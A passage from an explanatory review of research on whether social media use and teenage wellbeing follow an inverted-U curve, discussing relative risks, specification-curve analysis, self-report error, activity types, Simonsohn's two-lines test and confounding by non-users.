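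Few girls are in the heaviest group, which limits how much it adds to the total number with low satisfaction. If heavy use caused the whole gap, and every girl above seven hours dropped to the light users' level of risk, the share of all girls with low satisfaction would fall from about 21% to 20%, or by around 8,000 girls in every million. For the wellbeing of teenagers in general, this change matters more than the gap between heavy and light users, which is relevant to a heavy user's own risk.

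By the same estimate, 18% of girls who browse for one to three hours have low satisfaction, slightly less than among the lightest users. The difference is too small to rely on, but the figures don't support the idea that the risk starts rising after the first hour.

Helliwell and colleagues also compare social media use with a sense of belonging at school. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of belonging is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as the gain associated with moving from the 90th to the 10th percentile of social media use. For British and Irish girls, it is four times as large. The comparison is a little unfair to social media because it relies on linear correlations. Helliwell and colleagues also expect the correlations to overstate both effects, because happy students are more likely to feel that they belong and unhappy ones may turn to social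 media.

### Depression, and the objection to blended measures

The relative risks are higher for depression. Haidt and Rausch rely on Kelly and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to meet the criteria for depression as girls who spent less than one hour. By Haidt and Rausch's calculation, the corresponding ratio is 2.45 for sleeping less than seven hours a night, 2.56 for being harassed online, and 1.22 for being in the poorest fifth of families rather than the richest. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users, so the higher risk applied to many of them.

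But these ratios compare raw percentages, without adjusting for other differences between the girls. The comparison with sleep has the same weakness as Przybylski and Weinstein's, because lost sleep may be part of the effect of heavy use.

Twenge and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which the risk of depression rose by 13% for each hour of social media use, and they calculate that someone with seven hours of use would be 91% more likely to be depressed than a non-user. The calculation assumes that every hour, starting with the first, adds the same amount of risk. This is the simplest form of the displacement hypothesis, and it fits badly with their own warning against assuming a linear relation.

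In a preprint, *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* (2026), Haidt and Rausch trace the disagreement among researchers to two habits. One is reporting correlations without relative risks. The other is "blending", their term for combining social media with other technologies, girls with boys, and depression with broader measures of wellbeing.

Their main example of blended outcomes is a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. The overall measure combined anxiety and depression with outcomes such as social wellbeing. Social media use had a correlation of 0.18 with anxiety alone and 0.13 with depression alone.

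Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues had earlier reanalyzed the data from a 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski, whose measure of wellbeing included whether a child shares toys. When they looked only at social media and at symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, the typical correlation was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. Averaging across groups and questions could hide the girls' figure. The average for girls and boys is −0.12, and if half the questions concerned things that social media doesn't affect, the overall average would be −0.06. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which is about 0.4% for the overall average and 4% for girls alone.

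Combining different outcomes in one measure is a problem when studying whether heavy use makes girls depressed, but it is less clearly a mistake when studying whether use makes life better or worse overall. If social media makes some people more anxious but also improves their friendships, a measure that includes both may correctly show a net effect near zero.

Replication Index points out that researchers can always get a larger association by choosing the group and outcome where the link is strongest, so it matters whether they made that choice in advance. PISA offers a partial check because its data are separate from those Haidt and Rausch reworked, and the gap is again larger for girls, at three times the size of the boys' gap. But dividing the data further can also weaken the case, since boys show no clear gap in three of the six PISA regions.

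Twenge and colleagues suggest that the choice of statistic helps explain why official reports on social media disagree. Another chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) compares three prominent reports and gives a different explanation. The reports cited similar kinds of research but had less than 1% of their sources in common, and they differed in how accurately they cited studies, how openly they acknowledged limitations and how strongly they worded their conclusions.

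### Whether social media is a safe product

Haidt and Rausch make all this part of a broader argument that social media platforms are not safe products for young people. They call a platform safe if ordinary use neither substantially raises young people's risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harms, such as bullying and sexual blackmail. They count five hours a day as ordinary because it is about the American average. They present seven lines of evidence that the platforms fail this test: surveys of young people; surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians; companies' internal documents; comparisons of heavy and light users; studies that follow people over time; experiments in which people cut their use; and natural experiments, such as the arrival of fast internet in some places before others. They ask readers to judge as a jury would in a civil case,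 by whether harm is more likely than not, because they think that wrongly making children wait until 16 does little harm compared with wrongly calling the platforms safe. Juries are now hearing such cases, and in March 2026 one in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026).

The psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) reviewed Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* and called his account a tale "searching for evidence". She cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media. She also argued that young people who already have mental health problems may use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch dispute her reading of the studies that follow people over time.

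They also argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among teenagers since the early 2010s. But when Helliwell and colleagues applied the British and Irish link between social media use and life satisfaction to the hours Americans spend on it, they found that heavier use in the United States explained only 8% of the extra fall in wellbeing there for girls and 5% for boys.

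Much of the product safety argument has little to do with how many hours people spend on an app. A 14-year-old can meet a blackmailer on her first evening. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* observes that casinos keep 13-year-olds out because the environment is built to exploit people, not because long-term studies showed that gambling causes anxiety. Exploitative design may be a good reason to regulate a product, but it doesn't show at what level of use wellbeing peaks.

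Haidt and Rausch also set benefits aside. In one survey they cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media makes them feel more connected to what is going on in their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch consider this irrelevant to safety, since teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. But whether another hour of use raises or lowers average wellbeing depends on both the benefits and the harms.

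One part of their argument bears on the rising side of the curve, where light users in PISA are more satisfied than non-users. Haidt and Rausch suggest that non-users may be worse off because nearly everyone else is on the platform. They cite a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on their campus were giving up the apps too, they would on average pay for it to happen. Light users could therefore be more satisfied than non-users in every survey even if everyone would be happier without the platform.

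## The view that hours of use reveal little about effects

A curve of wellbeing against hours compares people who differ in much more than their hours. Some researchers argue that heavy users were often already struggling, and that the link between hours and wellbeing is tiny in any case. Others argue that "hours" lumps together activities that have little in common, such as messaging a friend and watching strangers' videos. Either argument is a problem for the Goldilocks reading and for the reading that harm starts early, because both readings treat hours as a dose.

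### Who the heavy users are

Odgers (2024), in *The great rewiring*, writes that hundreds of researchers, herself included, have looked for large effects of social media and found no associations, small ones or mixed ones. She attributes the links that appear over time to mental health problems that preceded the social media use.

UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*, an account of a TED talk by Odgers, describes problems that may precede heavy use. Odgers calls caregivers' mental health by far the strongest predictor of children's mental health. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million children lost a parent to drugs or firearms. Teenagers are also more likely to go online when they feel anxious or depressed. A 15-year-old with a severely depressed mother may spend her evenings on her phone because nobody at home talks to her. Her low wellbeing brings down the average for heavy users, but taking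 her phone away would not make her home happier.

Selection of this kind could produce the whole falling side of the curve. But if sociable, contented teenagers are drawn to social media, selection could also make a harmful product look harmless in a survey, so a weak association does not prove a weak effect. Odgers denies only that social media is a major cause of mental health problems for most teenagers, which leaves room for a modest effect, or a large one on a few. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, written from Haidt's side of the dispute, calls her position "reverse predictability". Only studies that follow the same teenagers over time can test that position.

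### Running every defensible analysis

The claim that the association is tiny rests largely on work by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who started from a problem with large surveys. A survey may ask a teenager dozens of questions about mood, self-esteem and technology, and a researcher has to choose which answers count as wellbeing, which count as use, and what to control for. Each combination gives a slightly different result, and readers usually see only one. With a hundred thousand respondents, even a very small correlation will pass the usual test of statistical significance.

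Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn and colleagues proposed in 2015, addresses this by running every defensible combination of analytic choices, each called a specification. The researcher sorts the results from most negative to most positive to form a curve, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each point. A reader can then see whether a published result is typical or extreme.

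In 2019 Orben and Przybylski applied the method to three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's thesis, shows the calculations. The simplest case is the American Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, which had five questions on sadness and suicide. Any one or more of the five could serve as the measure of wellbeing, giving 31 possibilities. There were two ways to score them, three measures of technology use (devices, television or the average of both), and a choice of whether to include controls. That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 specifications. Britain's Millennium Cohort Study had 24 questions for teenagers and 25 for caregivers, and the same reasoning gives nearly 604 million specifications, of which Orben ran 20,004.

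The next table gives the median result for each survey. The coefficients show how many SDs wellbeing changes when technology use rises by one SD.

| Survey | All specifications | One type of use only |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | −0.035 | −0.071 (electronic devices) |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | −0.005 | −0.031 (social media) |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | −0.032 | −0.056 (social media) |

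In each of the three surveys, technology use explained a median of 0.4% or less of the variation in wellbeing. Individual specifications could give higher figures, and for social media alone in the British data the median was 0.9%.

Chance does not explain the association. Orben subtracted the estimated link from the data so that no relation remained, then drew 500 random samples and repeated the whole analysis on each. None of them produced a median association as large as the one in the original data.

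To judge the size of technology's link with wellbeing, she ran the same analysis for things that should have little to do with wellbeing. In the Youth Risk survey, eating potatoes had a negative link 0.86 times as strong as technology's. In the British data, wearing glasses had a link 1.45 times as strong. She concluded that the effects of technology are probably too small to justify a change in policy.

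Eating potatoes presumably doesn't lower wellbeing, so differences between families can produce a correlation of this size without any effect. But harmful behaviors can have correlations this small too. In the same British data, binge drinking was only 1.02 times as strongly linked to low wellbeing as technology use was, and few people would conclude from this that binge drinking is fine for 14-year-olds.

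In Britain, the median association was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them, so nearly all of it disappeared when teenagers with similar families and circumstances were compared. This is what we would expect if Odgers is right. However, the controls included how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, object to the same controls in a later study by Orben and Przybylski. The school questions asked how often teenagers felt unhappy there, which is close to controlling for the outcome. And if heavy use drives a girl away from her parents and the distance makes her unhappy, holding closeness constant removes part of the harm from the estimate. But if the bad relationship came first, leaving closeness out would wrongly attribute its effect to the phone, and a single survey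 can't show which came first.

All of these models were also straight lines, which can miss an inverted U, so the small medians are no evidence against one.

Anyone who summarises this research makes a similar choice about which studies to include. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compare three expert reports that have almost no sources in common. They warn that poor synthesis can lead to policies that fail or do harm. Reviewers can draw different fair samples from a large literature, so low overlap alone doesn't show that any of the reports was wrong, but it does weaken appeals to authority. Odgers, for example, cites a review by the American National Academies that agrees with her, but a reader would need to know which studies the reviewers picked, and why, before counting it as independent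 support.

### How well people know their own hours

Nearly every curve so far depends on people's guesses about their own use or their children's. *Improving Measurement*, the next chapter of Orben's thesis, cites a 2016 study by Scharkow that checked people's estimates of their weekly internet use against logs. Only a third of the estimates were accurate, while 42% were too high and 26% too low. Heavy users tended to report too little and light users too much.

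Errors like these change the shape of the curve in ways that depend on the kind of error. On the invented curve from the start, wellbeing peaks at 7.2 after two hours and falls to 6.4 at six. Suppose real use follows a bell curve around an average of three hours, and people's guesses contain random error that varies as much as real use does. Those who report six hours then really average only 4.5, because the group includes many people who guessed too high. Those who report one hour really average two. The survey curve's peak therefore moves away from the average, from two hours to one, and the curve is flatter, falling about 0.3 points between its peak and six reported hours instead of 0.8.

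The pattern Scharkow found has the opposite effect. If everyone reports a figure halfway between their real hours and the average of three hours, the true peak at two hours appears at two and a half. Someone who spends eight hours reports five and a half, so the decline looks steeper per hour than it is. Because both kinds of error occur, a reported peak could be too low or too high, and Przybylski and Weinstein's estimated peak of 1 hour 57 minutes for smartphones is much less exact than it sounds.

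*Screens, teens, and psychological well-being* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used a better measure, diaries in which teenagers recorded their activities on one or two specific days, usually in slots of 10 or 15 minutes. The study covered 17,247 teenagers (4,573 Irish, 790 American and 11,884 British). The researchers used the Irish and American data to form hypotheses, which they preregistered before the British data came out. They also decided in advance that a correlation weaker than 0.10 would be too small to matter in practice.

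*Improving Measurement* found that the screen use people recalled correlated only weakly with the use they recorded in diaries, at 0.18 in Ireland and Britain and at 0.08 or less in the United States. Recalled use also had the stronger link with wellbeing. In Ireland, its median coefficient was −0.15, compared with −0.06 for weekday diaries and −0.07 for weekend diaries. In Britain, the medians were −0.08 for recalled use and −0.02 for diary use. The researchers had expected screen use in the last half hour before bed on weekdays to go with lower wellbeing, but in Britain it went with very slightly higher wellbeing (0.03).

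Recall gives the stronger link, which is puzzling if it is only a noisier version of the diary, because random error should weaken a link. Perhaps a teenager in a bad mood overestimates both their hours and their troubles. The British survey in the specification-curve study fits that explanation, since the median association was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own wellbeing and about zero when caregivers rated it. That difference could also arise because caregivers fail to notice that a teenager is unhappy.

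A diary kept for a day or two may also be a poor guide to someone's habits. A boy who usually plays games for four hours may have spent the recorded day at his grandmother's. In their 2020 commentary, Twenge and colleagues make this point and add that the recall questions and diaries often covered different things. American teenagers reported how often they used devices, from never to every day, whereas the diaries recorded minutes. When the commentary compared matching recall and diary measures of weekday gaming in Ireland, the correlation between them rose to 0.33, which is still low for two measures of the same activity. The diaries give good reason to distrust recalled hours, but they don't establish that the true association is as small as the one found using diaries.

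### What people do with the hours

Even a perfectly accurate log of hours does not record what people did in them, and the mix of activities can create a peak by itself. Suppose each hour of messaging raises wellbeing a little and each hour of scrolling lowers it by the same amount, however long people spend on either. If people spend their first two hours messaging and any further time scrolling, wellbeing plotted against total hours rises for two hours and then falls. Someone who read the peak as a limit on screen time would tell people to stop messaging after two hours, even though more messaging would still raise their wellbeing.

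Helliwell and colleagues compared seven online activities in the PISA data and found that they fell into two groups. For social media, gaming and browsing for fun, average life satisfaction peaked at less than an hour a day. For communication, news, learning and making content, it peaked at one to three hours. Past the peak, satisfaction fell faster for the first group than for the second, where boys' satisfaction barely changed with use. But light users of social media, games and browsing were more satisfied than light users of the other activities.

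The number of hours at which students are most satisfied therefore depends on the activity. But selection may explain part of this pattern, because students choose their activities as well as their hours. A student who spends three hours a day learning online may be unusually keen on school, and one who messages for three hours needs someone to message. The activities also overlap. A girl who reports seven hours of messaging probably also reports a lot of social media use, so part of the decline in satisfaction at high levels of messaging may be due to other activities.

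Diary studies also find differences between activities, but they sort them differently. Sanders, Parker and colleagues (2019), in *Type of screen time moderates effects on outcomes in 4013 children*, used diaries from Australians aged 10 to 15. More educational screen time went with better school results and no worse health or mood. More gaming went with better school results but worse health and mood, and more television went with worse results on all three. No coefficient reached 0.07 SD. Chang (2025), in *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, found that British teenagers who spent more time on any of four screen activities were less happy with their looks. Social screen use and internet browsing had the worst associations, which extended to other parts of life.

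The link between use and wellbeing also differs by platform. Helliwell and colleagues used a 2021 national survey in Mexico to compare what they class as platforms for social connection (WhatsApp and Facebook) with platforms for algorithmic content (X, Instagram and TikTok). After controlling for social and economic background, they found that people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives. Frequent users of X, Instagram and TikTok had more negative emotions and more symptoms of poor mental health. The favourable links were weaker at high rates of use.

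The unfavourable results come mainly from Mexico. A survey of 17 Latin American countries recorded which platforms people used, but not for how long. Its results for algorithmic platforms were mostly less favourable than those for connection platforms, but not unfavourable. Among respondents under 25, the coefficient for life satisfaction was 0.054 for connection platforms and 0.005, effectively zero, for algorithmic ones. Connection platforms did better in 11 of the 17 countries, significantly in five, and algorithmic platforms did not do significantly better in any.

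The labels are not very precise. Facebook also ranks its feed by algorithm, so the presence of an algorithm can't be what separates the groups. The platforms also had very different audiences. In Mexico, 76% of people used WhatsApp and 61% used Facebook, compared with 17% for Instagram and 11% for TikTok. The few who had taken up TikTok by 2021 may have differed from other Mexicans in ways the controls did not account for.

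Comparisons between countries also support this view. In countries where students spend more time on online communication, under-25s tend to be happier relative to older people (a correlation of 0.46), while average hours of social media have no significant relation to their relative happiness. Correlations between national averages are weak evidence about individuals, but these results fit badly with the idea that hours of social media alone determine how young people feel.

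### Whether blending hides harm

People who think social media does harm largely accept that total screen time is a poor measure, but they conclude that this measure hides the harm. In 2020 Twenge and colleagues criticized the diary study for blending, which Haidt and Rausch also object to.

They point out that 80% of its diary measures recorded only whether a teenager had used a screen, on the day or near bedtime, and not for how long. If light users are happier than non-users, comparing all users with non-users can easily show no difference even when heavy use is harmful. The study also combined social media with television and phone calls, and girls with boys. When they separated these in the British diaries, about twice as many heavy users of social media as light users had clinically relevant depressive symptoms, and the pattern was clearest among girls. In the Irish data, 12.0% of teenagers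 with heavy weekday screen use had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users.

Orben's figures show the dilution. In Monitoring the Future, the median for social media alone (−0.031) is about six times the median for all technology (−0.005). In the British survey, the social media median is nearly twice the overall one, because the overall figure includes gaming (0.013) and owning a computer (−0.003). A specification curve counts each measure once, regardless of how much people worry about it, so its median depends partly on what the survey asked.

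However, the linear association remains small even when activities are separated. Even in the British data, social media use explains only about 1% of the variation in wellbeing, and the doubled risk among heavy users could still reflect selection. The objection also weakens some of the evidence for the inverted U, because curves for time on "computers" or "devices" combine different activities, just as the near-zero averages do.

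### Different curves for different people

Averages may hide differences among girls as well as between girls and boys. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues argued in 2020 that the effect of social media on wellbeing differs from adolescent to adolescent. An average effect near zero could mean that social media affects no one, or that it helps some teenagers about as much as it harms others.

In *How should we investigate variation*, Johannes, Masur, Vuorre and Przybylski think that current research on these differences concentrates on describing the individuals in a sample and neglects what the sample can show about everyone else.

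Counting the individuals helped or harmed can mislead. Suppose social media has no effect on any of 100 teenagers, and researchers estimate a separate coefficient for each one from a few weeks of answers, with a typical random error of 0.1 either way. If they treat any estimate beyond 0.05 in either direction as an effect, they will report that social media helps about 31 of the teenagers and harms about 31 others.

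Johannes and colleagues propose first comparing statistical models to check whether the data support any variation between people. They would then have researchers estimate how the true relations are spread across the population and compare that spread with a range of effects too small to matter. If the average were −0.05 with an SD of 0.05, and anything between −0.10 and 0.10 counted as negligible, about 16% of people would have a harmful relation large enough to matter and almost nobody would have a beneficial one. For researchers who want to know about a particular person, they recommend studying that person intensively. Otherwise, they suggest looking for characteristics that explain why some groups differ from others.

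Real variation between people would also mean that the peak of the average curve need not be the best amount of use for anyone. Suppose half of all teenagers do best at zero hours and half at four, and wellbeing falls away from each peak at the same rate. The average curve is a smooth inverted U with its peak at two hours, which is too much for half of them and too little for the rest.

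## Is the relation really an inverted U?

The average curve may have no peak. Most of the evidence for an inverted U is that a quadratic with a negative squared term fits the data better than a straight line. That shows the relation is curved, but not that wellbeing rises before it falls.

### Why a quadratic can find a false peak

A fitted quadratic can rise and then fall even when the data show no rise, because it cannot stay flat over a range and then drop. Suppose equal numbers of people use an app for zero, one, two and so on up to seven hours a day. Average wellbeing is 7 in every group up to five hours, 6.5 at six hours and 6 at seven. The best-fitting quadratic starts at 6.9, climbs to 7.1 at about two and a quarter hours, and then falls. It rises at first only because that brings it closer to the drop at six and seven hours. With enough people, its squared term would be highly significant,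 even though light users are no happier than non-users.

A quadratic test can mistake a relation that rises and then levels off for an inverted U. Simonsohn (2017) points out in *Two-lines* that, under realistic conditions, a quadratic can classify the logarithm, which never stops rising, as an inverted U every time. It can also miss a real U, however much data the researcher has.

In *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), Simonsohn reanalysed a survey in which 188 workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7 and supervisors rated the workers' creativity. The published quadratic peaked at 4.5, suggesting that use above that went with less creativity. But 38% of the workers had AI-use scores between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had scores of 6 or more. The curve turned down at the top mainly because it had to fit the steep rise at the bottom. When Simonsohn left out the lightest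 users, the inverted U disappeared.

### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The test supports an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and each slope is statistically significant by itself. The true relation doesn't have to be straight, because each line only estimates the average slope over its part of the range.

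The difficulty is where to split the data. The procedure in Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) has five steps:

1. Fit a flexible curve, which can take almost any smooth shape, and find its highest point away from the ends.
2. Mark the stretch around that point where the curve is nearly as high.
3. Split the data in the middle of that stretch, fit the two lines, and note how strong the statistical evidence is for each slope.
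4. Move the split towards the line with the stronger evidence, so that the weaker line gains data. If the evidence for the falling line is three times as strong, the rising line gets three quarters of the people in the stretch.
5. Fit both lines again and check their signs and significance.

Simonsohn calls the fourth step "Robin Hood" because it takes data from the rich line and gives it to the poor one. This makes a real U easier to detect, but it means the split does not estimate the best number of hours. The two lines don't have to meet, because forcing them to can produce false positives. Simonsohn added a correction after a reader found that the test gave false positives about 20% of the time when scores were much noisier on one side than the other.

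Some researchers instead use Lind and Mehlum's test. *Does internet use promote mental health among middle-aged and older adults*, a study in China, warns that the sign of a squared term is too weak as evidence and applies this test to hours online and depression. Simonsohn objects that the test is valid only if the true relation is quadratic, which is the assumption in doubt.

### The slopes on each side of the peak

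The main Goldilocks studies come close to a two-lines test. Przybylski and Weinstein cite an early version of the test that Simonsohn and Leif Nelson published on their blog, Data Colada, in 2014. This version splits the data at the quadratic's peak. The next table gives the slopes for English 15-year-olds, in points on the 14-to-70 wellbeing scale per extra hour.

| Activity | Below the peak | Above the peak |
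|---|---|---|
| Films and television, weekday | −0.04 (flat) | −0.90 |
| Films and television, weekend | +0.09 | −1.09 |
| Games, weekday | 0.00 (flat) | −0.60 |
| Games, weekend | −0.02 (flat) | −0.63 |
| Computers, weekday | +0.01 (flat) | −0.89 |
| Computers, weekend | +0.15 | −0.93 |
| Smartphones, weekday | +0.80 | −0.53 |
| Smartphones, weekend | −0.10 | −0.83 |

"Flat" marks slopes that did not differ significantly from zero. All eight activities show a clear fall in wellbeing, but only three show a significant rise, and two of those rises are tiny. For weekend television, wellbeing rises by less than half a point, or about 0.05 SD, over nearly five hours. The largest rise is for weekday smartphone use, at 1.6 points, or 0.16 SD, in just under two hours. Przybylski and Weinstein read the flat slopes as support for their hypothesis. The slopes do support the claim that moderate use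 goes with no harm, but not the stronger claim that too little use goes with lower wellbeing.

The straight lines also show that the quadratics fit poorly at the low end. For computers on weekdays, the published coefficients imply a rise of about 3 points between zero hours and the peak. The straight line over the same range rises by 0.04 points, and the upper limit of its confidence interval is a quarter of a point. For smartphones on weekdays, the quadratic instead underestimates the rise, at only 0.2 points. The peak positions in the English study come from these same quadratics, which is another reason not to treat them as exact.

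However, a flat line can include a short rise. If wellbeing climbs during the first hour and then slips slowly over the next three, the average slope up to four hours is about zero. Przybylski and Weinstein saw wellbeing rise before it fell when they plotted the data. Simonsohn compared ways of choosing the split and found that using the quadratic's peak was the worst at detecting a real U. A Robin Hood split might therefore reveal more rises in the English data than the published slopes do.

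The American data support the rise more strongly. In the 2016 survey, children's functioning rose by 0.132 SD per hour of device use below the peak and fell by 0.130 SD per hour above it. For television, the slopes were +0.061 and −0.137. All four slopes were significant, even with extensive controls, and the device result held in the 2017 round (+0.149 and −0.138).

Those rising slopes are based on few distinct answers. The device peak is at 1 hour 19 minutes, so the line below it covers only three of the six possible answers (none, less than an hour, and one hour). Only 1,380 children, or 3.9%, used no devices, and 4.1% watched no television.

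Of the four tests, only the one for television in 2017 failed, because the slope was negative both below the split (−0.054) and above it (−0.145). The split was at about one hour in 2016 but at 2 hours 11 minutes in 2017, which may partly explain the failure. Children who watched for two hours, the most common answer in 2016, were above the split in that round, where the slope was negative, but below it in 2017. Przybylski and colleagues accepted the result as a failure of the hypothesis, but the test could also have failed because the quadratic put the split in the wrong place.

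### Who the non-users are

If wellbeing rises mostly within the first hour of use, the rise depends heavily on people who report no use at all. In PISA, satisfaction rises between no use and a little use, then barely changes through the one-to-three-hour group.

That step appears for both sexes in all six PISA regions, ranging from 0.05 points for girls in Asia to 0.65 for girls in the Middle East and North Africa. But the worldwide averages exaggerate it, because non-users are most common in regions where students are less satisfied overall. About 14% of girls in the Middle East and North Africa don't use social networks, compared with 3% in Western Europe. Averaging the gaps within regions, weighted by the number of students, gives 0.21 points for girls and 0.23 for boys, instead of the worldwide 0.31 and 0.30.

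Poverty could produce a similar distortion within a region. *Adolescent ICT use profiles and creative thinking*, another PISA analysis, notes that students who rarely use digital technology for school may come from less advantaged homes, which could explain some of their lower scores. Isolation could have the same effect. *The mediating role of social media disorder* cites research by Boniel-Nissim and colleagues in which teenagers who were not active on social media had lower life satisfaction and less peer support than active users.

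Other non-users seem to be doing very well. In most regions, girls who never browse social networks were the most likely to rate their satisfaction 10 out of 10. In Latin America they were 65% more likely to do so than the heaviest users. Some may have strict but attentive parents, or a full life offline, though the PISA data do not show whether either is true. An average for non-users therefore includes both teenagers who are content without social media and others who lack money, friends or permission.

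The mix of non-users changes with age. In the American survey, older children used devices much more (age and use had a correlation of 0.44), so many of the non-users were probably young children without a phone. Brown reported that in South Australia, non-users of social media had the best wellbeing among the youngest girls but the worst among the oldest boys. That result does not depend on fitting a quadratic, because Singh's team compared three groups. It is good evidence that older non-users report worse wellbeing, but the middle group is too broad to show that wellbeing rises as hours increase.

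### More very high and very low scores at both ends

The answers of non-users and the heaviest users in PISA also vary more. Among boys, the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2.83 for non-users, 2.22 for those who browse one to three hours and 2.88 for those who browse more than seven. The figures for girls are 2.95, 2.33 and 2.88. Twenge and colleagues found that boys in both extreme groups more often gave scores from 0 to 4 and also more often gave a 10.

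This could mean that both groups are mixed. Some heavy users may have many friends, online and off, while others have nobody else to spend the evening with. It could also mean that some students did not answer seriously. Twenge and colleagues point out that more than seven hours and a score of 10 are the highest available choices, and some students may pick the highest choice every time, which would make heavy use look better than it is.

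Students who jump between the two ends of a scale would have a different effect. Suppose satisfaction has nothing to do with social media, but 2% of students answer every question with either its lowest or its highest option, at random. Half of them land among the non-users and half among the heaviest users, and their average satisfaction is 5. Because both groups are small, these few students lower the averages noticeably:

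| Average satisfaction | Non-users | 1 to 3 hours | More than 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys in PISA | 7.09 | 7.38 | 7.20 |
| Boys in the invented example | 7.11 | 7.38 | 7.01 |
| Girls in PISA | 6.40 | 6.64 | 6.07 |
| Girls in the invented example | 6.35 | 6.64 | 6.43 |

The example produces an inverted U where no relation exists, and its standard deviations at both ends are within 0.1 of those in the real data. Among boys, two careless students in a hundred would be enough to account for both the rise and the fall. Among girls, the same share would account for the whole gap between non-users and moderate users, but only about a third of the drop among the heaviest users.

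The 2% is invented, and careless answers cannot explain the whole pattern. Scores also vary more than usual among students who report browsing for five to seven hours, which someone choosing only the ends of the scale would not report. Girls in that group average 6.26, already 0.38 points below girls at one to three hours, whereas the difference for boys is only 0.09 points. Joking teenagers are also unlikely to explain the American rise, since caregivers answered the questions. But the example shows that a few careless answers can bend the ends of a curve when few people are there, so Przybylski and Weinstein's concern about teenagers who report implausible hours also applies to those who report no use.

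### Studies that do not find the curve

Chang's diary study of British teenagers also tested the Goldilocks hypothesis and found "little support" for it. Chang controlled for how happy the 14-year-olds had been at age 11 and looked for a curve in three ways: predicting happiness at each level from zero to 12 hours, adding squared terms, and dividing the hours into thirds. Happiness fell steadily as social screen time and internet browsing increased. It hardly changed with more gaming or video, even at 12 hours.

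There were a few hints of a benefit. Teenagers in the middle third for weekend video were happier with their lives, families and school work. But a few favourable results could easily arise by chance across six areas of life, four activities and two kinds of day.

Diaries avoid some recall errors but are poorly suited to studying non-users. Only 45% of the teenagers recorded any social screen time in their weekday diary, although nearly all 14-year-olds at the time presumably used their phones to keep in touch. A zero in Chang's data usually means a day without social screen time, so it is weak evidence about teenagers who never socialize on screens. The steady decline is harder to dismiss, because someone who is online for six hours on a random day is probably a fairly heavy user generally.

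A Swedish survey found that wellbeing was flat at low levels of screen time and then dropped. Carlander, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Showed That Limiting Daily Screen Time Could Help to Avoid Mental Health Issues*, asked 4,002 children aged 8 to 17 about their screen time on the previous day and their symptoms of anxiety and depression. Symptoms did not differ significantly up to about two hours, then rose, and were nearly twice as high at seven or more hours as at two. The researchers say this partly confirms the Goldilocks hypothesis, but it supports only the part about heavy use, because children with no screen time did not have more symptoms.

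The Swedish result is not strong evidence against a rise either. No screen time was the lowest of six possible answers and lay 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so very few children can have chosen it. A modest difference between them and light users would be easy to miss. Linear, quadratic and cubic models also fitted the data about equally well.

*Time Spent on Social Media Applications in Relation to Depressive Symptoms* reports a J-shaped curve between total social media use and depression among young adults, with depression highest among heavy users. When the researchers analyzed messaging apps and content-based apps separately, symptoms rose with hours of use for both, and neither curve differed significantly from a straight line. The bend in the total may therefore come from combining the two types of app, though the separate tests also have less power to detect a bend.

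*The Goldilocks dilemma* (Nennstiel and Ullrich, 2026) is the most direct check on the PISA curve. Nennstiel and Ullrich analysed 159,185 students in 24 OECD countries and at first found the highest satisfaction at one to three hours of use a day. When they controlled for socioeconomic status and being bullied, the relation between use and satisfaction was no longer significant for boys. For girls it shrank but kept its shape, with non-users and those above five hours up to 0.32 points below moderate users. The shape varied considerably between countries. Nennstiel and Ullrich consider lower satisfaction above five hours, particularly among girls, their most robust finding.

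The evidence that wellbeing falls at high use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it rises at low use, at least for girls. In the English and American studies, wellbeing falls above every split point, and in PISA the fall begins among girls whose answers are not at the end of the scale. The rise is clearest for phones and other devices, at about 0.16 SD, but it depends on a few per cent of young people who differ from the rest in ways that surveys only partly measure. For most other activities, a long flat stretch followed by a decline describes the data at least as well as an inverted U.

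## Does heavy use cause lower wellbeing?

Suppose that every daily hour of social media costs every user exactly 0.1 points of life satisfaction, starting with the first hour. Suppose also that people who never use it score 6.9, perhaps because many of them are poor or isolated, while everyone else would score 7.5 without it. A survey would then record the scores in the last column:

| Hours per day | Score without social media | Loss from use | Score in the survey |
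|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 6.9 |

These scores form an inverted U that peaks at two hours a day, even though social media raises nobody's wellbeing. A company that mistook them for a dose-response curve would expect non-users to gain 0.4 points by starting to use social media for two hours a day, when they would actually lose 0.2.

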